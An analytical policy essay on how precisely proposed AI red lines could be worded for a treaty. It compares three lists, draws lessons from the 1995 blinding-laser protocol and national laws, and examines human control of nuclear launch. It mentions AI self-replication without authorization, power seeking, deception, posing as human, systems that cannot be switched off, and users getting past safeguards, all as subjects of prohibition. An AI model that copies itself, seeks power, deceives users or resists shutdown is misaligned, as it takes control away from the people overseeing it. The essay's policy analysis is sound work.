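# How precisely proposed AI red lines can be defined

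## What the Global Call and similar proposals would prohibit

In AI policy, a red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that the ban's supporters consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Proposed red lines include keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons and stopping AI systems from copying themselves onto new computers. Scientists and campaigners have published several lists of red lines, usually describing each in about a sentence. To turn one of these descriptions into a treaty article, a government would need to know which cases it covers and how to tell whether a country or company had crossed the line.

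The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter asking governments to agree on prohibitions of this kind. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it on 22 September 2025 at the United Nations meeting for its 80th anniversary. The organizers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 people and 70 organizations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and a few senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By late July 2026, the campaign's French-language page,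 *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, showed totals of over 300 people and 90 organizations.

The letter contains no specific prohibition. The signatories list dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and urge governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with the lines already operational and robustly enforced. In the FAQ on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the organizers suggest a more modest timetable, in which by the end of 2026 a UN General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations or a group of willing states could launch them. Even on that timetable, treaty text would have come later. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework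 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

### The prohibitions in the campaign's FAQ

The Global Call's list of prohibitions is in its FAQ, after a disclaimer from the organizers. They write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", that the definitions will have to come out of "scientific-diplomatic dialogues", and that the FAQ's answers may not reflect the view of every signatory. It would be unfair to read the list as a set of draft articles, but it is the closest thing the campaign has to a text that negotiators could start from.

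The organizers do not explain in the FAQ why they left the red lines undefined, but one of them has explained a similar choice. In the discussion under their launch post on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*, the organizer wrote that they deliberately avoided centring the letter on "extinction risk" because doing so would have stopped most of the heads of state and organizations from signing. A precise definition of, say, an autonomous weapon would plausibly have deterred some signatories too.

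The FAQ has ten examples. Five of them make useful test cases, because they differ so much in what they ban and in whom they bind. As the text stood on 30 July 2026, they were:

- AI control of nuclear launch. States would not delegate "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI systems. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform the leader, and authorize, transmit and carry out a launch order.
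- Lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Nobody would deploy or use weapon systems to kill a person "without meaningful human control and clear human accountability".
- AI posing as human. Nobody would use or deploy systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" and do not disclose that they are AI.
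- Self-replication. Nobody would develop or deploy systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".
- Weapons of mass destruction. Nobody would deploy systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", or that violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

The other five concern mass surveillance and social scoring, cyberattacks, the safety of children, superhuman persuasion of large populations, and the "termination principle", which prohibits systems that people could not switch off immediately after losing control of them.

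The organizers define red lines as prohibitions on things too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but three of the five examples allow exceptions. An autonomous weapon is acceptable with enough human control, a human-sounding system if it discloses what it is, and self-replication with authorization. People disagree about whether rules like these are red lines at all. What each of the three prohibits depends mostly on its qualifying phrase, and two states could both agree to "meaningful human control" and mean quite different things by it.

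Quotations from the FAQ also need a date, because the organizers have rewritten it since the launch. They now cite a March 2026 report on the misuse of AI, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, as a possible basis for a red line. The copy of the FAQ in the LessWrong post does not mention this organisation, which oversees the chemical weapons treaty. The cyberattack red line is also longer now. The excerpt in a news item, *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance*, ends with agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", and the earlier wording apparently ended there too. The July 2026 version adds three kinds of attack that the ban would cover "at minimum", including fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure. The core of the self-replication red line is the same in both versions.

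### Two other lists

An earlier proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among leading AI scientists, including Chinese and American ones. *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, has five lines, on replication, power seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. All five concern what AI systems do or are able to do. The scientists called the list non-exhaustive and wanted methods for testing the lines to be ready before there was any serious risk of a system crossing them.

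A third list comes from the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, a conference held in London in December 2025. In a closed session, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society across 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* synthesises that discussion. Staff transcribed it, removed the names and drew out the ideas that had "notable support", without claiming full consensus. Nobody negotiated the wording, so a difference of a word or two between this list and the others may be an accident of note-taking.

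The table sets the operative wording of the three side by side.

| Prohibition | Global Call for AI Red Lines, FAQ of July 2026 | IDAIS, March 2024 | The Future Society, Athens Roundtable, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No "delegation" of launch authority or critical command decisions | No such line | No system with "the capability to autonomously execute or trigger a nuclear launch" |
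| Autonomous weapons | No killing without "meaningful human control" and "clear human accountability" | No such line | No selecting or attacking people without "meaningful human control"; "explicit human confirmation" before lethal force |
| Posing as human | No system that deceives users about being human | No such line | No such line |
| Self-replication | No system "capable of" it without "explicit human authorization" | No system "able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance" | No line on copying; a ban on systems that update their own weights |
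| Weapons of mass destruction | No system that "facilitate[s]" their development | No system that "substantially increase[s]" the ability to design them | No answers that "can assist malicious actors" in developing them |

(Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.)

Only the prohibition on help with weapons of mass destruction appears in all three lists. Self-replication also came up in London, but as a risk rather than a separate red line. Only the FAQ's list includes posing as human, though articles by people close to the campaign also mention it.

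The proposals agree less than the organizers suggest. The Global Call's FAQ claims that the same six domains "surfaced independently" at every workshop they convened: uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. (Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with AI help, compared with a stated baseline without it.) That may well be true of the subject headings, but "independently" is generous, given that the campaign's own organizers ran the workshops. The list also doesn't name nuclear launch or posing as human. Agreement on a heading still leaves the wording open. The three texts use three different verbs for weapons of mass destruction, and only the scientists' version gives any indication of how much help is too much.

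The organizers credit their self-replication red line to a consensus of Chinese and US scientists, but the wording differs. The campaign asks only for human "authorization", where the scientists asked for "approval and assistance", and it changes "improve" to "significantly improving".

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Some of these differences are in substance as well as wording, because the three lists do not all prohibit the same kind of thing. The clearest account of the distinction is in *AI red lines* (2025), a World Economic Forum article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI. It divides red lines into unacceptable uses and unacceptable behaviours.

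A use prohibition restricts what people, companies or states may do with an AI system. For example, the FAQ's nuclear line forbids a government to hand over launch authority to an AI system, but does not specify how the software must work. A behaviour prohibition restricts what an AI system itself may do, whatever anyone tells it. Russell and his colleagues give the example of an AI agent that must not spy on people through webcams, even where spying would help it carry out a legitimate request. They expect governments to enforce use prohibitions mostly by punishing violations afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviour prohibitions, governments could also impose design requirements before a system goes on sale.

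The same harm can fall under both headings. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, applies both to impersonation. The use prohibition forbids a person to direct an AI system to impersonate someone, while the behaviour prohibition requires developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even when instructed to. If a fraudster gets a chatbot to pose as a bank clerk, the fraudster breaks the first rule and the chatbot's developer breaks the second.

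A third kind of rule, which neither article separates out, is a capability prohibition. It bans building or releasing a system that is able to do something, whether or not the system ever does it. The Athens wording on nuclear launch is an example. If a state built a system that could fire its missiles without human involvement, but kept it switched off and left launch authority with the president, it would comply with the FAQ's rule because it would have delegated nothing. It would still violate the Athens wording, because the system would be able to launch the missiles.

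Self-replication shows the gap between behaviour and capability more clearly. The World Economic Forum article would prohibit AI systems from autonomously creating copies of themselves. A model might be able to copy its weights to another machine and start running there without anyone's permission, given the chance, but never do so. It would comply with this rule but violate the IDAIS wording, under which no system should be "able to" do this.

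The Global Call's FAQ has only two headings, uses and behaviours, and the organizers describe behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which also covers capabilities. Self-replication is listed under behaviours, yet the text bans systems "capable of" it. The cyberattack line has the same wording, and the termination principle also concerns a property of the system, that nobody can switch it off. At the launch, Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, reported that the behaviour category covered an AI's "ability" to develop chemical weapons or to replicate itself, which is a natural reading. The Future Society does write of "use cases, behaviors or capabilities", but its report groups the lines by subject and doesn't say which kind each one is.

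The weapons line is harder to classify. It is also listed under behaviours, but it uses "facilitate" where the self-replication line uses "capable of". A system might facilitate a weapon by actually helping someone, or by being the sort of system that would help if asked the right way. The difference matters for a model that has dangerous knowledge behind safeguards (refusal training, filters and limits on access). The biological weapons line in the OECD site's article is plainly about behaviour, because it requires the system to refuse every request for such help, so a model that reliably refuses would comply. The same model would breach a line about capability however well it refuses, because it still has the knowledge, which anyone who got past the safeguards could use.

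The organizers seem to lean partly towards defining red lines by capability. They write that AI companies' safety policies have begun to put the behaviour lines into practice, and those policies use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a rule begins to apply. Under the one rule they quote, which covers models above a critical level of skill at cyberattack, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. A treaty could copy that arrangement, but a halt that ends once safeguards are specified is not a prohibition "under any circumstances".

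The FAQ's lines also begin to apply at different stages of a system's life. The weapons line covers only deployment, so a laboratory could train a model able to guide someone through making a pathogen and keep it in-house without breaking any rule on the list. The self-replication line also covers development, so a laboratory that trained a model able to copy itself without permission would breach it before anyone outside had used the model, and possibly before its own staff had tested for that ability.

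## What makes a prohibition precise enough for a treaty

Besides the stage of a system's life at which a rule begins to apply, a treaty article has to settle several other points. Six questions cover most of what its drafters need to decide:

- Whom does the rule bind? A treaty binds states, which then have to pass laws for their companies and citizens.
- Which act does it ban? Developing, deploying, using and handing over a system are separate acts, and a laboratory can do one without the others.
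- What object does it cover? "AI system" could mean a trained model, the product around it, or a simple program that follows fixed rules.
- Above what threshold does it apply? Words like "substantially" and "significantly" stand in for an amount that nobody has chosen yet.
- With what intent, or without whose authorization? An accident may or may not count, and the treaty has to say who can give permission.
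- With what exceptions?

A draft can cover all six questions and still leave a real case undecided, because it has a wording gap or an evidence gap. A rule against driving "too fast" has a wording gap, because two people can watch the same film of a car doing 90 km/h on a wet road and disagree about whether the driver broke the rule. A limit of 80 km/h closes the wording gap but can leave an evidence gap, because nobody may be able to prove how fast a car was going on an empty road with no camera.

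A case is clear if the wording of the rule settles it, and borderline if competent readers of that wording disagree about it. Under a numerical speed limit, nearly every journey is a clear case, even if the police never learn of it. Better drafting reduces the number of borderline cases, but it can't supply evidence and sometimes makes evidence harder to get. For example, a rule against deliberate speeding is easy to understand, but the police would have to prove that the driver meant to speed.

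### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995, diplomats in Vienna agreed to ban laser weapons that blind people. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has only four articles, so it is easy to apply all six questions to it.

| Question | Answer in the Protocol |
|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The states that join, which must also train their armed forces to avoid blinding people |
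| Which acts? | Using the weapons, and transferring them to anyone; it does not cover making or storing them |
| What object? | Laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, as their only combat function or as one of several |
| What threshold? | Incurable, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes |
| What intent or authorization? | The purpose of the design counts; nobody has the power to authorize an exception |
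| What exceptions? | Blinding as a side effect of legitimate military laser use, including use against optical equipment |

The score in the fourth row comes from the Snellen chart, the eye chart with letters that get smaller line by line. Someone with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet away to read what a person with normal sight can read from 200 feet.

*New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross who attended the talks, describes how the diplomats arrived at these answers. The hardest word to settle in Article 1 was "specifically", which the American delegation had proposed. The Americans said it covered any laser that had blinding among its functions. The French read it as "exclusively", which would have let an army keep a blinding laser by giving it a second function, and the British would have preferred "primarily".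 The Red Cross delegate argued that a ban shouldn't depend on an ambiguous word, especially one that would be hard to translate. The delegates then wrote the American reading into the article, in the phrase about sole and partial combat functions. Finding the case on which delegates disagree and deciding it in the text is probably the most reliable way to resolve an ambiguity.

Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification measures, which the conference had no time to negotiate. The chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Since "produce" is hardly ambiguous, the obstacle here was an evidence gap, which the delegates avoided by banning only use and transfer.

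The delegates took the threshold from medicine. The Americans wanted a precise figure so that states could establish whether someone had violated the Protocol, and proposed 20/400, the World Health Organization's definition of blindness. Austria's draft used the organization's wider category of "blindness and low vision", which starts at 20/200. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, advised the delegates to use neither. A Snellen score measures how blurred a person's sight is, which suits diseases such as cataracts, but a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended testing what the injured person could still do. The delegates knew that the scale suited laser injuries badly and did not measure lost field of vision, but they kept it because no other measure had international recognition. They added a description in words because non-specialists would not have understood the number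 alone.

Even a crude numerical threshold can therefore work in a treaty if everyone already accepts the instrument used to measure it. But the threshold only defines how bad an injury must be to count as blindness. The Protocol bans weapons based on what they were designed to do, which an eye chart cannot measure.

Two cases from the time show the remaining gaps. In the first, a soldier aims a laser at an enemy's binoculars, and the beam blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that this blinding is deliberate and direct, so Article 3's exception for side effects cannot apply. A government that wanted to use the laser could answer that the article expressly mentions lasers "used against optical equipment". Both sides would agree on every fact, so the gap is in the treaty's wording.

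The other case is an American laser system mounted on an M16 rifle, which the US Army was about to buy in 1995. The manufacturer described its main purpose as detecting and jamming optical equipment. It could also blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away, and the Army had not ruled out using it for that. If blinding was one of the system's combat functions, the Protocol prohibited its use, but an outsider could have learned whether it was only from the designers' papers and the Army's plans. In contrast, outsiders could learn the purpose of a portable laser sold by Norinco, a Chinese firm, from a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its major applications.

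The Pentagon cancelled the rifle system during the Vienna talks, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. Doswald-Beck thought states were following the general purpose of the Protocol rather than its wording, which, read literally, would have let them keep lasers for use against optics. She wrote less than a year after the conference, so this is early evidence, but it suggests that a treaty with some borderline cases can still work if the parties broadly want the same thing.

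### Can the threshold be arbitrary?

People in AI policy disagree about whether there is a standard test for when the proposed red lines have been crossed, and whether there needs to be one. The fullest argument about this took place in autumn 2025, in the comments under the campaign's launch post on LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs the site, complained that almost none of the FAQ's examples had a clear trigger. He understood a red line to be an identifiable threshold, followed by drastic action once someone crosses it. He thought AI systems had arguably crossed the weapons line already, and that many of them were being passed off as human. On self-replication, he saw models improving steadily on the relevant tests, with no particular score at which everyone would naturally agree to stop.

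He wrote three red lines in the style of the FAQ. They would prohibit deploying AI systems that threaten the jobs of any substantial fraction of the population, systems that communicate inaccurate things or serve as propaganda tools, and systems that take water from nearby communities during a shortage. He considered all three terrible, and he couldn't see what distinguished them from the campaign's examples. He also expected trouble later, because people had signed the letter with very different prohibitions in mind.

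Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, replied for the campaign. He accepted that red lines on AI behaviour have a grey area, but argued that governments can create a threshold where no natural one exists. He compared AI with nuclear power and aviation, where, in his account, the red line is a number, such as a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. He said that number could have been ten times higher or lower, so long as there was a threshold. The treaty would not have to contain the number, since a technical body could work it out and revise it as the science improved.

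Segerie also offered some more precise red lines. One would ban any system that a panel of experts, chosen by an international institution, judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. Another came from OpenAI's safety policy, under which a model reaches the critical level for self-improvement if, for example, it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

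Habryka's three parodies are bad rules for different reasons, and only one clearly has the vagueness he was complaining about. The line on jobs is vague because "substantial fraction" could mean 2% or 40%. The line on inaccuracy is fairly clear, but it would ban every existing chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. The line on water is clear enough for a hydrologist to apply, but a local water shortage is a matter for local authorities rather than a worldwide prohibition.

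The World Economic Forum article by Russell and his colleagues lists three properties of a good red line, which help to separate these complaints. Clarity means that the banned behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means that a violation is a severe harm which most societies already condemn. Universality means that the rule applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. Habryka's rules on inaccuracy and water fail on unacceptability, however clearly they are worded. This reasonably answers his question about what distinguishes the campaign's list, because most people would consider helping someone to build a biological weapon a severe harm.

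It doesn't answer his complaint about triggers, though. Russell and his colleagues concede that advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether it is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Their definition of clarity also requires a rule to be both well defined and measurable, but a well-defined rule can be impossible to measure with present methods, which is an evidence gap. Universality is difficult to combine with exceptions, and their own line against AI systems physically attacking people has one, "(possibly)", for authorized military uses.

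Segerie is right that a threshold may be arbitrary. In the laser negotiations, the delegates could have chosen 20/400 instead of 20/200 without ruining the Protocol, but both were points on a scale that doctors everywhere already used. Similarly, an annual accident probability helps a regulator only if engineers have an agreed way to estimate it. For AI, there is often no agreed scale. If one government says that a model may raise a novice's chance of making a pathogen by at most 10%, another can accept the number and still get a different result by testing different novices on different tasks. Errors in the tests, discussed in a later section, add to the problem.

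Treaty drafters can sensibly leave some details to a technical body, but not all. The Vienna delegates could have let a medical committee choose the eyesight score with little effect, because the Protocol would still have described the kind of injury in words and the kind of weapon by its purpose. But if they had let the committee decide what "specifically designed" meant, the committee would have decided whether the American rifle was legal. Governments would probably have refused to sign without knowing the answer, or else each would have signed with its own answer in mind, as Habryka feared.

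A treaty could delegate the numerical threshold and the method of measurement, but not the choice of what to measure. It would have to name the harm, the acts it bans, the parties it binds, any exceptions, and anyone who can authorize them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does roughly this, with a test of purpose in its main text and lists of chemicals in an annex. Segerie's proposal for an expert panel delegates far more. The experts would decide what probability is "non-trivial" and how to estimate the chance that a system kills everyone. No accepted method exists for that estimate, so a government that ratified such a treaty would mostly be agreeing to follow the panel's decisions.

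The treaty would also need rules for changing the number. David Manheim, another commenter on LessWrong, mocked unenforced red lines with an old joke about a reservoir whose managers, when the water gets too low, move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". A technical body that can revise its own threshold faces the same temptation each time a popular new model is about to exceed it. As a precaution, the treaty could let the body tighten a threshold by itself but require the member states' consent to loosen it. The treaty should also contain a starting value, or at least some agreed cases, because otherwise states would have nothing to apply until the body finished its work.

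### Narrowing the grey area

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's site, describes a drafting method based on agreed cases. Drafters set one boundary beyond which behaviour is definitely acceptable and another beyond which it is definitely unacceptable, with a grey area between them. They then assign particular cases to one side or the other until the remaining ambiguity is too small to matter.

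The delegates negotiating the ban on blinding lasers all accepted ordinary range-finders that happen to blind someone, and rejected lasers made only for blinding. Lasers with several functions were a less clear case, and the delegates added a phrase to make those unacceptable too. They left the question of binoculars unresolved, perhaps because the few states most concerned had presented the wording as the only possible compromise.

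The article's example is a ban on AI systems that seek power. Answering a question persuasively presumably doesn't count as seeking power. It is less clear whether obtaining more computing resources to finish a harmless task for a user does. The article suggests that drafters could draw the line at actions that give a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", or add a list of special cases.

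The suggested definition leaves most of the ambiguity unresolved. A coding agent can achieve more after it installs a useful program or its user gives it a password, but the drafters would still have to decide whether the increase is substantial, which is the question they began with. The list of special cases looks more promising, because two governments can agree that an agent may install software its user asked for but may not secretly open a bank account, without agreeing on a general theory of power. Someone would have to keep extending the list as new products created cases it didn't cover.

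The article suggests that self-replication, by contrast, might be easier to define because it involves identifiable actions. How far this is true depends on what counts as a copy and who counts as having authorized it, which a later section discusses.

The method also can't help when governments disagree about the cases themselves. Drafters can narrow a grey area that comes from careless wording, but if one state wants to keep a weapon and another wants to ban it, working through examples will show them exactly where they disagree. They may then prefer a vague phrase that both can sign.

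Even with a perfect definition, a treaty would still need evidence that systems comply, which the article treats as a separate challenge. It puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show before release that their systems will not cross the line. It concedes that for many systems built on large language models, "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough and users keep finding prompts that get around their safeguards. The article argues that the required level of safety should depend on what people need to be protected from, and that developers who can't reach it must design something else.

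That position is consistent, but it greatly affects drafting. Suppose a treaty says that an AI system must never help a user make a nerve agent, and requires proof of compliance before release. If no developer can supply the proof, the treaty in effect bans every large language model, though it mentions only nerve agents. A state can't tell how much it is giving up unless it knows what level of proof is required, so the treaty itself should specify that level.

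### What national rules offer as models

Negotiators usually work from existing texts, and national prohibitions would be an obvious source of wording. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. It covers jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models but still influence how others deploy and regulate them: the European Union and 19 others, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites. They relied on the original texts rather than summaries, used AI models to help extract provisions, and had outside experts check the findings for each jurisdiction.

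The search produced 101 documents containing 127 prohibitions. The documents ranged from statutes in force to guidelines, strategies and unpassed bills. The researchers classed each prohibition by its target. Their use and capability prohibitions are much the same as those in the red-line proposals, but they had no category for behaviour, because legislatures almost always regulate people and companies. Instead, they counted outcome prohibitions, which ban a harmful result regardless of design or intent.

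| Target of the prohibition | Number | Share in binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 90 | About half |
| Capability | 24 | A fifth |
| Outcome | 13 | Not stated |

Legislators have evidently found it easier to write enforceable rules about uses. A regulator can treat a forbidden use of AI like other forbidden conduct, often under existing criminal or online safety law. The EU's AI Act includes binding bans on scraping images of people's faces and on sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions. But as Schwab and colleagues point out, authorities can enforce a rule about use only after someone has broken it, whereas they can test for a capability before release.

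None of the 127 prohibitions defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The closest measure in these laws is a count of the computation used in training. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. This count is easy to agree on but only loosely related to the harm. It determines which developers have extra duties to test their models and report incidents, but doesn't define which abilities a model must not have.

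The wording also varies widely between jurisdictions addressing the same danger. For loss of control over AI systems, for example, ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. An assessment framework in the Australian state of New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice bars developers from proceeding in certain circumstances. These rules differ on which act they restrict and whose permission counts, and Schwab and colleagues found no threshold or trigger that any two of them share.

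Most of the prohibitions (56%) also do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, which most resemble red lines, 27 specify no means of detection.

The researchers generally recorded one provision per section of a document, so in these counts a legislature that spreads its bans over many sections appears stricter than one that puts them in a single section. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the use prohibitions, and the study doesn't cover the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are. One of its authors works at The Future Society, which helped organize the Global Call, and Segerie helped check the data. Any resulting bias isn't visible in the main conclusion, which is that national practice largely cannot provide the basis for an agreement on red lines. The study also left out defence and national security, so it offers no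 models for a rule on nuclear launch or autonomous weapons.

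## AI control of nuclear launch

Nuclear-armed governments' promises about their own forces are the closest thing to a model text for a red line on nuclear launch. These promises differ on how much of the launch process a human must control, and the Global Call's wording also leaves this unclear.

The FAQ's ban on delegation covers two things. The first is "nuclear launch authority". Only a few known people in each nuclear-armed state hold it (in the United States, the president alone), and ordering a launch is a single act. The second, "critical command-and-control decisions", is much more open-ended. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025), a presentation to the Pugwash disarmament conference, divides nuclear command and control into four functions: monitoring the situation, making decisions, directing forces, and keeping continuous control of the weapons in peacetime and crises. The decisions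 include moving nuclear weapons as well as using them, and directing forces includes sending orders to disable or destroy weapons. On this account, sending a missile submarine to sea is a command-and-control decision, but admirals could reasonably disagree about whether it is critical.

### From warning to launch

Launching nuclear weapons in response to an attack takes roughly seven steps. Procedures vary between countries, and governments keep many details secret, but the steps show how much depends on which half of the FAQ's red line a state has accepted.

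1. Detection. Satellites and radars pick up what may be missiles, and software separates them from reflected sunlight and other noise. Nobody at this stage has the authority to launch anything, so a state that automates the work delegates no launch authority.
2. Assessment. Officers judge whether the warning is real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. Since he had no power to launch, a state could replace him with software and comply with the first half of the line. Whether it complied with the second half would depend on whether judging a warning to be false counts as a decision.
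3. Advice. Staff tell the leader what is happening and set out the options. An AI system could draw up the list, and the leader would be unlikely to choose an option that was missing from it. The leader would still hold the authority to launch.
4. Decision. The leader orders an attack or declines to. If a state lets software give the order, it has delegated launch authority on any reading.
5. Authentication. People and machines check that the order came from someone entitled to give it. Software that rejects a false order arguably makes a critical decision, so the second half of the FAQ's line could ban a safety device that prevents unauthorized launches. The organizers presumably don't want that.
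6. Transmission. Communications networks carry the order to the crews. Software that relays an order holds no launch authority, but software that a state allows to compose a valid order by itself does.
7. Execution. The crews launch the weapons. If a state replaced them with software that fires on receiving a genuine order, the leader would still have made the decision, so the first half would probably allow it. The state would, however, have removed the last people able to refuse.

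The first half therefore clearly covers the fourth step, and the other six only where software could start a launch without an order from a person. The second half might cover all seven steps.

### What governments have promised

Official texts place human control at different points in this sequence. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes most of the texts in the table below. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The other main sources are UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), and The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

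| Text | Operative words | Where a human is required | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Information and execution | National policy document |
| US, UK and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution | Joint working paper |
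| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision | Each government's account of a meeting |
| US defence authorization act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution | Statement of policy in national law |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over command, control and communications systems | The systems as a whole | Non-binding resolution |
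| Russia, May 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified | National report to a treaty conference |
| US, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Information and execution | National report to the same conference |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Decision | Speech at the UN |

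The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge by the three Western powers much broader than the statement by Biden and Xi. Warning and assessment inform a president's decision, so a state that fully automated them would break the pledge if those actions were critical, but it would still comply with a promise about the decision alone. The American law protects the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision. That would count against replacing missile crews with software, but the quoted words do not mention the warning that the president receives.

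The US government's own wording has also changed. In 2022, it promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The sentence Kimball quotes from its 2026 report leaves out those words, so it could mean a human at every action, critical or not, or only one human somewhere in the process. A 2023 draft of an American-led declaration on military AI repeated the pledge about informing and executing decisions, but, as Kimball notes, the published versions do not contain it.

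Resolution 80/23 calls broadly for human control and oversight over whole systems but does not indicate how much oversight is enough. It also makes a narrower request, urging nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This is closer to a usable rule, but "initiate" is ambiguous. If an automated warning prompted a president to start deciding, a strict reader might say that the system had initiated the decision.

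In its FAQ, the Global Call for AI Red Lines describes its nuclear red line as "a principle already agreed upon by the US and China". This is about half right. After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024, both governments reported that the two leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence supports the first half of the red line, on launch decisions, but does not mention the second half, on other critical command-and-control decisions. The leaders also signed no agreement that defined "human control" or gave either country a way to check the other's compliance. Their affirmation has political value, but negotiators would have to do more drafting to turn it into a treaty.

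The vote on resolution 80/23 a year later shows that the agreement extended little beyond that sentence. According to the UN, 118 states voted for the resolution and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. No nuclear-armed state therefore voted in favour. By comparison, a broader resolution on military AI had passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

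Most of these governments have promised not to let AI systems launch their missiles, so their votes should not be read as support for doing so. A state could have objected to the demand for oversight of entire systems, to the request that it publish its policies, or to the preamble, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Still, the vote suggests that states are more likely to accept a treaty clause if it covers only the decision to launch.

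The General Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). It therefore produced no agreed rule on AI, although Russia and the United States had both described their policies in their national reports. La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026) reports that in November Mexico's foreign minister said his country was leading an initiative under which humans would always take part in decisions to use weapons of mass destruction. The initiative covers chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones, but it applies only to decisions to use them.

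On 4 December, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, none of which has nuclear weapons, called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned specifically about AI in command and early-warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report.

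### A narrow clause and four hard cases

A clause restricted to the decision might read:

> No state party shall allow an automated system, whether or not it uses AI, to decide to use a nuclear weapon. For each attack, a person with the legal authority to do so must order or confirm the use of nuclear weapons and their targets. That person must do so after the events that prompted the attack, and must be able to refuse.

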